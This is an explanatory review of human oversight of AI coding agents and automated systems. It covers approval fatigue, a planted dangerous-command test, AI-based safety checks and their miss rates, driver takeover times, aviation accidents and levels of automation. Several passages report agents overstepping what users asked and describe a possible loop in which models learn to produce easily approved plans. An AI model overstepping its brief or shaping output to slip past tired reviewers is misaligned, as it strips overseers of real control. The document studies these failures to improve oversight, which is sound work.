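AI agents can work unattended for longer and longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest 0.1% of work stretches by its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although half of all stretches still lasted less than about 45 seconds. Longer runs raise neglect time, which should let one person supervise more agents, but they also leave that person more work to review.

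Say that an agent runs for $T$ minutes, that instructing it takes $a$ minutes, and that reviewing its work takes $b$ minutes for every minute it ran. Then

$$FO = \frac{T}{a + bT} + 1,$$

which can never exceed $1/b + 1$, however long the run. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0.2$, a ten-minute run gives a fan-out of 3.5, a one-hour run 5.3 and an eight-hour run 5.9. Making runs eight times as long, from one hour to eight, doesn't free up enough time for even one more agent. If a long run is also harder to review per minute, because later steps depend on earlier ones, fan-out can fall. Olsen and Goodrich made a similar point about robots. A robot that takes its orders in formal logic might work alone for ages, but writing the orders could take longer than the robot saves.

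The number of agents one person can supervise, called the fan-out, depends mainly on how thoroughly they review the output. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens (pieces of words) per second, while adults read about 5. Reading everything would therefore take over six minutes for each minute of output, which gives a fan-out of less than 1.2. The real gap is smaller because agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish, but anyone who runs several agents at full speed must still leave most of the output unread.

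Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several agents, and found that running three at once was most common. They then built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention, and tested it with 16 developers on short tasks. With the dashboard, developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The dashboard probably helped developers notice stuck agents sooner, but it did little to make the agents' work easier to check.

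### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem grows with use. The person who oversees an agent is usually also its user, who wants the job finished but is supposed to judge at every step whether the agent should continue. To do this, they would need to follow a record of the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it used and the messages between its parts, which grows faster than anyone can follow. The agent also keeps asking for permission, and because nearly all the requests are harmless, people stop paying close attention to what they approve (*approval fatigue*). They also lose awareness and skill, as people who monitor any automation do.

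Mitchell and colleagues add that weak oversight may affect later models, because developers often train models on people's reactions. A tired user may approve a plan because it is short and reads well. If developers count that approval as a success in training, the next model will produce more plans that are easy to approve, and users will scrutinise them even less.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anyone can confirm the double role by looking at how companies design their agents, and the reading speeds support the claim about the record. There is now a good deal of data on approval fatigue. The training loop is supported mainly by argument. Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" loop and give no example of a model that went through it, though they cite research in which people preferred models that flattered them. The loop would occur only if developers used hurried approvals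 as a training signal without checking them against anything else. Developers also train models on feedback from other AI systems, which would weaken the loop, but Mitchell and colleagues reply that such training also makes human feedback a less reliable corrective.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they can't adapt.

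### How often people approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before it took many kinds of action. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

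A better test is to plant a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with. The testers were also working on a project set up for the study, where they had little to lose. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace these requests with an automated check. But even if careful developers caught three times as many such commands on their own projects, they would still miss more than half.

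Even an alert user can't supervise an agent well if its approval requests don't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, which the user can't judge from the request. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products are a bare command on a single line.

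Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A tool that infers what the user wants from past approvals may therefore be learning from approvals the user gave without really considering them. Some participants also had agents that did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions, which a permission check would not catch.

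### How programmers watch and review

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers rarely watched their agents work. They put their effort into writing instructions and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the result afterwards. To make the review manageable, many assumed that the agent had followed its plan, that code which passed its tests was correct, or that a quick look would reveal any problem. When they knew too little about a programming language or library to judge the code, they tended to trust the agent.

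There were exceptions, such as a developer who read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another developer found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. That makes intervening laborious even for someone who notices the problem early.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, which leave little to watch. A later survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), suggests more watching, with 57% reporting that they watch an agent's output and intervene when needed. Tasks may have grown since 2025, or people may describe themselves as more watchful than they are. Passi also co-wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which relies on the same interviews, so the two papers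 don't independently support the same conclusion.

### Experience or complacency

Anthropic's usage data can be read more favourably. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newer users, so the increase may not reflect complacency. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when it matters. The same users who accept 97% of permission requests reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they do scrutinise some things.

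Anthropic mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention, and new users may approve each step only because that was the default setting. Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. About a third supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped the agent because they already had what they needed.

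The main difficulty is that an interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors people miss. The table uses Anthropic's two rates, and all its other numbers are invented.

| Per 1,000 turns | Newer user | Experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in which the agent goes wrong | 40 | 150 |
| Interruptions | 50 | 90 |
| Interruptions of a turn that was going wrong | 30 | 60 |
| Share of bad turns interrupted | 75% | 40% |

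In this example, the experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but catches a much smaller share of the errors. Other invented numbers would make the experienced user look better. To find out which case is closer to reality, researchers would need to know how often the agent went wrong, what share of those turns the user stopped, and whether the user stopped them before the damage was done. They could measure this by planting harmless errors in developers' ordinary work and following the same developers for months. Anthropic's experiment comes closest, but it tested approvals instead of interruptions and did not follow anyone over time.

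*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, gives some reason to doubt that active supervision catches security flaws. Users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2% of turns and objected to the agent's response after about 46% of prompts. They objected about equally often regardless of how much of the code the agent wrote. Yet when the agent wrote all the code, it contained 0.47 new security flaws per thousand lines, about three times the rate when users shared the writing (0.15). Other differences between the projects may explain this gap. Still, users can object only to what they notice, and a security flaw is easy to miss in a program that otherwise works.

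### Using AI to supervise AI

When people can't keep up with AI agents, another AI system might be able to supervise them. In August 2026 Anthropic made AI supervision the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. In *auto mode*, a separate AI check reviews any action that could do real harm and blocks it if it seems dangerous or goes beyond what the user asked for. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve something it should block.

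In the experiment where testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the check blocked 89%. It did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, missing 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Anthropic accepts that auto mode might be worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, but the data suggest that few people do.

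Auto mode may well make results safer, but it also changes what the user can judge. In Anthropic's tests, the check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would stop about 40 harmless ones and eight dangerous ones. The other two would be among more than 9,900 actions that it allowed. Users have no practical way to find them, so they can't tell from their own work whether the check catches 80% of dangerous actions or 50%, and have to rely on tests by the company that sells it.

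Automatic correction can also hide problems from the user, as good regulation generally does. *Wink* (2026) describes a second AI system that watches a coding agent and corrects it when it strays. In one case, the agent ignored an instruction to use a particular review tool, and the second system got it to comply without the user stepping in.

People can still decide what they want done and what the agent may access or change, and they can judge whether a plan makes sense and whether the finished product works. The rejected plans show that these judgements are valuable, but they depend on the agent following its plan and on someone actually testing the product. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten experienced developers, those who most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time testing it themselves.

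Auto mode also returns difficult cases to the user. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. By then the user may have lost track of the work, which makes both the wait and the interaction longer. When an agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review its actions themselves. Fewer requests should leave them less tired when they do, but in Anthropic's experiment, about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when they had seen few requests.

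## Taking back control: handover, shared control and override

When Claude Code returns a blocked action to its user, the user usually has time to work out what happened. If a drone's motor is failing, though, its operator has to regain control before the drone falls.

### Six steps before a deadline

Suppose one of drone 3's motors starts to fail over the river, and the drone will fall in 60 seconds. To save it, the operator must detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do, gain authority over the drone (here by stopping the coordinating agent from steering it), act, and wait for the action to take effect. The intervention succeeds only if

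$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{authority}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{effect}} < T,$$

where $T$ is the time from the start of the fault until the harm. The times in this table are invented.

| Step | Normal time | Possible cause of delay | Delayed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 s | The operator is flying drone 2 by hand | 15 s |
| Understand | 10 s | The alert looks like a routing problem | 22 s |
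| Decide | 5 s | Neither riverbank is clearly free of people | 11 s |
| Gain authority | 3 s | The agent replaces the operator's first command | 11 s |
| Act | 2 s | The operator selects the wrong drone | 7 s |
| Wait for the effect | 20 s | The drone has 90 metres to descend instead of 60 | 30 s |

Without delays, the intervention takes 45 seconds, which leaves 15 seconds to spare. No single delay in the table is long enough to make the drone crash. But if the operator notices the alert late and then misreads it, the two delays add 22 seconds, and the drone falls before it can land.

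The last step, the descent, is easy to overlook because the operator has nothing left to do. It takes 20 seconds regardless of the operator's skill, so they must finish everything else within 40 seconds.

People don't always follow this order. A driver may brake before working out what is on the road, which helps because a slower car takes longer to reach the obstacle. Acting early increases $T$ only if the action suits the fault. For example, telling drone 3 to hover while the operator thinks would use up its remaining time over the water.

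Averages can also be misleading. An operator who needs 45 seconds nine times out of ten and 75 seconds the tenth time averages 48 seconds, well below the limit, but still loses one drone in ten.

### Transferring control

The ISO/IEC specification on controllability divides a transfer of control into *engagement*, in which a controller takes over a set of control points, and *disengagement*, in which a controller releases them. The transfer alone doesn't steer anything, so an operator who has just taken over drone 3 still has to act to save it.

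If the agent releases the drone before the operator engages, nobody is flying it, and if the operator engages before the agent releases it, both send commands. Airline pilots guard against both problems by announcing that they are taking control and waiting for the other pilot to confirm. The specification also allows engagement to include a confirmation.

Engineers in the European research project HAVEit built a similar rule into experimental cars. The automation gave up control only after detecting a clear sign that the driver had taken over, such as force on the steering wheel or a pedal. If the driver didn't respond in time, the car brought itself to a safe stop.

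ISO/IEC also warn that transferring control can create uncertainty for both parties. The operator may not know whether the agent has given up control of drone 3, and the agent may receive a command halfway through a turn, when its plan no longer fits. Designers should remove this uncertainty where possible and otherwise limit its effects.

The specification counts side effects among the costs of control. For the drone company, one side effect is that the operator leaves five other drones unwatched while dealing with one. The operator can reduce the cost by taking over fewer control points, for example by choosing drone 3's landing place and leaving its balance and rotor speeds to the software.

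### How long drivers take

Most measurements of takeover time come from automated cars. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from a request or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

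To find out what made drivers faster or slower, the researchers compared conditions within the same study.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the deadline | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
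| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A sound instead of a purely visual alert | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and for sound rest on five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers who had more time to take over took longer to do it, perhaps because they used the time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Takeover time therefore partly measures how urgent drivers think the situation is. A short takeover time can be a bad sign, since some studies found that drivers under pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

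The average of 2.72 seconds probably makes drivers look more ready to take over than they would be on the road. In most of the studies, the same people took over several times, and practice made them faster. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded. On the other hand, people may feel less urgency in a simulator than in a real car, and only five of the studies used real cars. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't establish a safe time limit, because crashes depend on the slowest responses.

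Newer work separates physical readiness from deliberate control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and counted a takeover only when the driver made a conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. They did not count a hand on the wheel. The time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations, possibly because the movement is almost a reflex, so it gives little indication of whether they have understood the road.

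A conscious input also doesn't prove that the driver understands the situation. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, which the review includes, drivers who had seven seconds before the car reached its limit responded after 2.89 seconds on average but still had low situation awareness.

Liang and colleagues therefore propose giving drivers their expected takeover time plus a buffer. In ten studies that recommended a total time, the average takeover took 2.65 seconds and the recommended total left a buffer of 6.00 seconds. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers about 290 metres in those 8.65 seconds, so its automation would have to detect the need for a takeover that far before the hazard.

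The six-second buffer is a rough figure. In eight of the ten studies, the researchers recommended at least the longest time they tested, so the average partly reflects which times they chose to test. Some researchers also judged success by safety and others by comfort. Older participants in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. But a very early request can look like a false alarm, and a driver who ignores it is in danger. Liang and colleagues conclude that the time should vary with the driver and the situation, which is a form of adaptive automation.

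The review also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, in which drivers took control in an average of only 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were presumably testing the cars and expecting to intervene, so their times may be a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

### Sharing the controls

Shared control can shorten an intervention because the person never lets go. In a car with *force feedback*, a motor turns the steering wheel towards the angle the software prefers while the driver also holds it. A simple version applies a turning force, or torque, of

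$$\tau = k(\theta^* - \theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the wheel's angle, $\theta^*$ is the angle the software prefers, and $k$ sets how strongly the software insists.

If $k$ is 0.1 newton-metres per degree, a driver who holds the wheel 20 degrees away from the software's chosen angle must resist 2 newton-metres. On a wheel with a radius of 20 centimetres, this feels like holding up a one-kilogram bag. If $k$ is ten times as large, it feels like a ten-kilogram bag, and some drivers won't manage it quickly. Depending on $k$, the same arrangement can therefore let the driver override the software easily or give the software almost full control.

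With a small $k$, the driver can immediately feel when the software steers differently, and can gain authority by pushing harder. This shortens both detection of the problem and the transfer of control. It helps less with understanding, because the force shows which way the software is steering but not why. A driver who has grown used to yielding may also follow the wheel when the software is wrong. Drivers also have to keep their hands on the wheel, which removes much of the appeal of an automated car.

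### The rider and the horse

Frank Flemisch and colleagues have used horse riding as a model for this kind of cooperation since 2003. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers turned ways of holding the reins into modes for automated vehicles. On a tight rein, the rider directs the horse closely. On a loose rein, the horse chooses its own steps and the rider influences the general course. On a secured rein, the horse mostly acts by itself. A driver could similarly move between close steering and light guidance without switching from full control to none.

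The model also supports keeping the number of modes small. Users can tell only a limited number of automation levels apart, even if engineers can build many more, and extra modes make mode confusion more likely.

Flemisch and colleagues point out that people don't ride tigers and have found zebras much harder to tame than horses. Similarly, an AI agent with a well-designed steering interface may still work poorly with its operator if it doesn't respond reliably. The horse-and-rider model also fits an operator controlling one machine better than an operator controlling six drones, because nobody can follow the feedback from six sets of controls at once.

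An override that returns a task to a person is useful only while that person can still do it. Flemisch and Baltzer (2022), in *Are Rider-Horse or Centaurs intelligent Human Systems Integration*, contrast a rider, who can still walk if the horse goes lame, with a centaur, whose human and horse parts can't separate. A human-machine partnership can change from rider and horse to centaur as people lose skills, for example when they rely so heavily on satellite navigation that they can no longer find their way without it. The loss may be harmless, just as never learning to ride is for most people, but it would matter to soldiers if an enemy jammed the signal.

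### Matching responsibility to the means of control

Flemisch and colleagues want designers to keep ability, authority, control and responsibility consistent with one another. Ability includes skill, enough time and suitable tools. Authority is what a person or machine is allowed to do. Control is the influence they actually exert, and responsibility is what people hold them to account for. Nobody should have more authority than they have the ability to use, or more responsibility than their authority and ability can support.

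The company breaks this rule if it blames the drone operator for every crash but lets the agent overrule the operator's commands. It also breaks the rule if the operator may take over at any time but needs 45 seconds to do so and usually gets ten. In the second case the operator formally has full authority, and the company may sincerely believe that a human is in control.

Madeleine Elish calls the result a *moral crumple zone* because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they could not really control, just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. This can also make the system less safe, because a company that blames the operator has less reason to fix the handover.

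However, being unable to act at the last moment doesn't always excuse someone. Flemisch and colleagues discuss a drunk driver who could no longer avoid a crash but had chosen to drink knowing they would have to drive. By the same reasoning, an operator who leaves the control room without telling anyone is responsible for what they then miss. So is a manager who assigns one person more drones than that person can supervise.

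If the person can't act in time, designers could give the machine more authority. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan argue in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (2012) that whether humans should have the final say depends on the context. Suppose landing software picks a safe action in 80% of emergencies, and an operator with enough time does so in 95%. If the operator has enough time in only a fifth of emergencies, waiting for them succeeds 19% of the time, so the software should act. If they have enough time in 95% of emergencies, waiting succeeds about 90% of the time and is the better choice.

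This calculation requires a good estimate of how often the software is right. The HAVEit engineers let their car take control in an emergency if the driver could not react fast enough, but also let the driver override it. They knew this left authority with someone who might be unable to use it, but accepted this because the law required drivers to be able to override the car.

### Air France 447

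On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French air-accident investigation authority, BEA, found in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, as it was designed to, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections.

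The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier. The two copilots did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, and their control inputs destabilised the aircraft. It then *stalled*, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

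The copilots failed to understand the situation. They had authority, because the autopilot had disconnected and the aircraft responded to their inputs. They also had 4 minutes and 23 seconds until impact, about 30 times the 8.65 seconds recommended on average for drivers, though they could have recovered only during part of that time. A study of takeover times would have stopped timing at their first control input, but in this case the inputs made the situation worse.

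It would be unfair to blame the copilots alone for this. They had to make sense of faulty readings with no warning, and BEA's 41 recommendations covered pilot training, flight simulators and cockpit design, among other things.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had given the MAX software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the nose pointed too high.

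MCAS took its data from a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019), by the Indonesian investigators, found that this sensor was faulty and that pilots had not been told about MCAS. The software responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down. The pilots repeatedly brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again, until they lost control.

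These pilots noticed the problem quickly and acted against it, but poor understanding kept them from regaining authority. Each correction lasted only until MCAS next activated. The cockpit had switches that cut power to the motor MCAS used, and the crew of the aircraft's previous flight had used them when the same trouble occurred. But a pilot had to realise that these were the right switches, and The Jakarta Post (2019) reports that investigators listed a lack of information about handling such failures among the causes.

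The previous crew handled the defect successfully but left an incomplete record of it. The airline did not repair it before the aircraft flew again, so the next crew faced the same defect. Molloy (2019) notes in *Lion Air Flight 610* that the final report listed nine contributing factors, so the software's design was only part of the cause.

Neither MCAS nor the Air France autopilot used machine learning, so hand-written rules don't guarantee control any more than they guarantee predictability.

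After the investigation, Boeing announced that MCAS would activate only if both of the aircraft's sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots would always be able to overpower it with the control column, so even a pilot who had never heard of MCAS should be able to hold the nose up. Boeing also promised new manuals and training.

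## Dividing the work between people and AI

Boeing's changes to MCAS returned some authority from the software to the pilots. This is an example of *function allocation*, which means deciding who does each task, who may overrule whom, and whether the arrangement can change during use. Designers have developed several methods for it since the 1950s, and the later ones mostly address faults in the earlier ones.

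### Comparing people with machines

In 1951, before the United States developed a national air traffic control system, a committee of its National Research Council compared the strengths of people and machines. Engineers call the result *Fitts' list*, after the psychologist Paul Fitts. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) includes a version with entries such as these.

| | Machines | People |
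|---|---|---|
| Speed | Superior | Comparatively slow |
| Consistency | Ideal for repetitive action | Tire, and learn unreliably |
| Memory | Good at literal reproduction | Better at principles and strategies |
| Reasoning | Fast and accurate, but poor at correcting errors | Slow, but good at correcting errors |
| Perception | Cope poorly with variation | Cope better with variation |

An engineer with such a list gives each task to whichever side does it better. In the drone fleet, software would hold each drone at its set height all day, and the operator would judge whether a crowded lawn is a suitable place to land.

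The entries go out of date as machines improve. Machines of 1951 coped badly with variation, but trained models now match people at many kinds of image recognition. A bigger problem is that taking one task away from a person changes the tasks that remain. Cummings describes self-driving trucks in mines that follow their routes so exactly that they wear ruts into the roads, which makes driving harder for people in other vehicles. Engineers had to program some variation into the trucks. Similarly, an operator who plans the drones' paths every morning learns where the wind is strong. If a routing model plans the paths instead, the operator has to check them without the regular practice that taught them what to check for.

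Cummings prefers to sort tasks by the kind of thinking they need and by how uncertain the situation is. The scheme builds on the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between practised skills, written rules and reasoning from knowledge. Machines suit tasks that need skills or rules, as long as their sensors are reliable and surprises are rare. When an Airbus lost both engines over New York in 2009, for example, the captain decided to land on the Hudson River, while the flight-control system calculated the best gliding speed and adjusted the aircraft's pitch. AI systems now do a good deal of reasoning that Cummings left to people, so sorting tasks by uncertainty remains more useful than sorting them by the kind of thinking they need.

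### Ten levels and four stages

A list assigns each task to either a person or a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, described a scale of steps between the two. Cummings gives a later version of this scale.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
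| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose the vision model proposes 1,000 landings, ten of them bad, and a busy operator overlooks 30% of the proposals but judges the rest correctly. At level 5, about 297 good landings would be left waiting for approval, while at level 6 about three bad ones would go ahead because the operator didn't veto them. Which is worse depends on how long a drone can safely hover and what is underneath it.

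Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. The scale therefore mixes authority with observability, and a designer may want to set the two separately.

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied the levels separately to each of the four stages of a task, from acquiring information to carrying out a decision. A drone might gather and analyse data with almost no help, suggest a landing spot at level 4, and then descend by itself once the operator has chosen, so a single level would describe it badly. Ten levels at each of four stages give 10,000 possible profiles, which makes the scheme far more useful for describing a design than for choosing one.

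The National Academies conclude that AI which helps people understand events is the most useful and the least likely to put them out of the loop. AI that completes a whole function, from gathering data to acting, is the most likely to do so, which fits the lumberjack effect. Intermediate levels of automation preserve more awareness than full automation, but generally not enough to prevent problems when the person has to take over.

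### What the levels leave out

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) objects that the levels assume one person, one machine and one well-defined task. But a drone operator works with six drones, several models and colleagues in the depot, on tasks that affect each other.

The middle levels also depend on the machine producing usable options and the person being able to judge them. Emilie Roth and colleagues studied military transport scheduling and found that the computer's options were usually obsolete because conditions or the commander's priorities had changed. People did better with a tool that let them adjust the settings behind the options and add options of their own, and they considered a wider range of plans than they might have thought of alone. This arrangement is hard to place on the scale because neither the person nor the computer generated the options alone.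 Judging options can also be difficult. Chess and Go grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was brilliant or a mistake, so a right to approve or veto it would have helped them little.

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, add that there is no proper guidance on choosing a level of automation for a particular setting, and that even the scale's creators came to rely on it less. Defenders reply that the levels were never meant as rigid design rules. Cummings found that the levels gave engineers untrained in human factors a language for comparing designs. The National Academies point out that a system's level can change during use.

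### Adaptive and adaptable automation

In *adaptive automation* the machine changes its own level of automation, and in *adaptable automation* the person changes it.

An adaptive system may respond to a set time, a critical event, a drop in the person's performance or a physiological measure such as heart rate. US Air Force fighters have a system that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It has saved several lives, according to the National Academies, though it may also make pilots complacent. Other adaptive systems hand tasks back to people from time to time. Studies have found that this can reduce workload, keep people engaged and help them retain their skills.

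With adaptable automation, operators order each change themselves, so they know it is coming and can prepare for it. But an operator may be too busy to give the order when they most need help. Gloria Calhoun reviewed the few studies that compared the two approaches and found that adaptable automation generally led to lower workload and better performance, and that people preferred it. Christopher Miller and colleagues suggest mixing the two. The drone company could let the operator decide who plans routes, but let the collision-avoidance software take over by itself when a wall is two metres away.

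Adaptation can improve performance while making the machine harder to predict. Suppose that a landing goes well only if the better-placed party handles it, and only if the operator knows which party that is. Under a fixed division, the better-placed party handles 80% of landings and the operator always knows who is in charge, so 80% go well. An adaptive agent gives 95% of landings to the better-placed party, but the operator guesses correctly who is in charge only 80% of the time. If the two are independent, the share that goes well is

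$$0.95 \times 0.80 = 76\%.$$

Although the agent divides the work better, the results are worse. If it announced each change early enough for the operator to be right about its choice 95% of the time, about 90% of landings would go well. These numbers are invented. For a real system, a designer would need to measure how well the agent chooses and how often the operator knows what it has chosen.

### Plays

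A *play* is a prearranged plan for people and machines that an operator can call with a short command, as in team sports. Miller and Parasuraman developed the idea for military systems. Each play has a goal, a set of permitted methods and some room for choice, which the operator can narrow when calling it.

A "storm" play for the drone fleet might require every drone to land within three minutes at one of eight approved sites. The agent chooses which drone goes where, and the operator may rule out the school. The operator can't predict each drone's site, but knows it will be one of the remaining seven and roughly when the drone will arrive. The play lets the agent adapt within limits the operator learned in advance.

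According to the National Academies, experiments have found that plays reduce workload, even in conditions they were not designed for, and that people find them easy to understand. Researchers have also used plays successfully to let several people control several drones. Their effect on awareness is less clear, and an operator who gives fewer, broader commands may notice less of what happens between them. In 2022 the National Academies found that nobody had yet combined plays with more advanced AI such as deep learning. The plan that a programmer approves before a coding agent starts work resembles a play, but the agent usually writes a new plan for each task, so the programmer has had no chance to practise with it.

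### An office game with five agents

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tested adaptive automation in a computer game in which a participant and an AI agent shared an office. They filed documents, shelved books, threw away rubbish and accepted deliveries at the door. Only the participant could pick up documents and only the agent could pick up their labels, so neither could file documents alone. A completed folder or a shelved book earned five points, and a piece of rubbish earned one.

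Fifty people aged 18 to 34 each played three eight-minute rounds with one of five agents, ten people to an agent. The agents differed mainly in what they did when their current task ran out or something more urgent came up.

| Agent | Response | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Stood idle or carried on | 206.0 |
| Low autonomy | Asked what to do | 197.4 |
| Moderate autonomy | Suggested an action and waited for approval | 203.3 |
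| High autonomy | Switched tasks and informed the participant | 210.9 |
| Adaptive | Picked one of these responses to suit the situation | 220.0 |

The adaptive agent followed rules that the researchers had written. For example, it fetched a label if it was confident about the colour the participant needed, and asked if it wasn't.

Teams with the adaptive agent had the best average score, but no difference in score between agents was statistically significant. The largest gap, 22.6 points, was smaller than the ordinary spread of scores among people with the same agent. Teams with the adaptive or the high-autonomy agent did accept significantly more deliveries than the other teams. Both agents could answer the door without asking, so the experiment is better evidence for letting an agent act alone on a simple, urgent task than for adaptation itself.

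The low-autonomy agent asked participants for instructions, but they responded to only 27% of its questions. Some said they had missed the messages because they were busy with their own work. Participants also disliked it when an agent suggested that they change what they were doing.

The researchers didn't measure how well participants could predict their agent, so the experiment can't show whether the adaptive one was harder to predict. One participant did ask for the agent to announce which label it was bringing, so they could choose a matching document. The study had no adaptable version in which participants set the level themselves. Missing a delivery was the only serious mistake either side could make, and people easily worked around wrong labels. The researchers also based the adaptive agent's rules partly on a pilot study of nearly the same game, so the rules may suit other work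 less well.

### Supervisor or teammate

Tsamados and colleagues think that changing levels is not enough for systems built on *foundation models*, which are trained on vast, general datasets and can be used for many tasks. In Sheridan's classic account, a supervisor plans the task, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Tsamados and colleagues argue that foundation models undermine most of these steps. The models process too much, too fast, for a person to follow. Their normal behaviour varies so much that the supervisor can't say what would count as abnormal, and they give poor indications of their own limits. Yet they depend on people more than older automation did, because someone has to write the prompts and check and correct the answers.

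Tsamados and colleagues call intervention after something has gone wrong *negative control*. They want more *positive control*, in which the person helps to shape the system's behaviour all along. Control is then something that people and AI produce by acting together. They set out four requirements for this:

- People and machines need a shared picture of the tasks, the roles and each other's limits.
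- They need to tell each other about changes, doubts and faults.
- They must be able to commit to an action, so that others can plan around it and notice a departure from it.
- They need conventions that grow out of working together repeatedly.

Commitment would help the drone operator because an agent that has committed to landing drone 3 in the park can't replace that plan two seconds later, while the operator is still typing a change to it.

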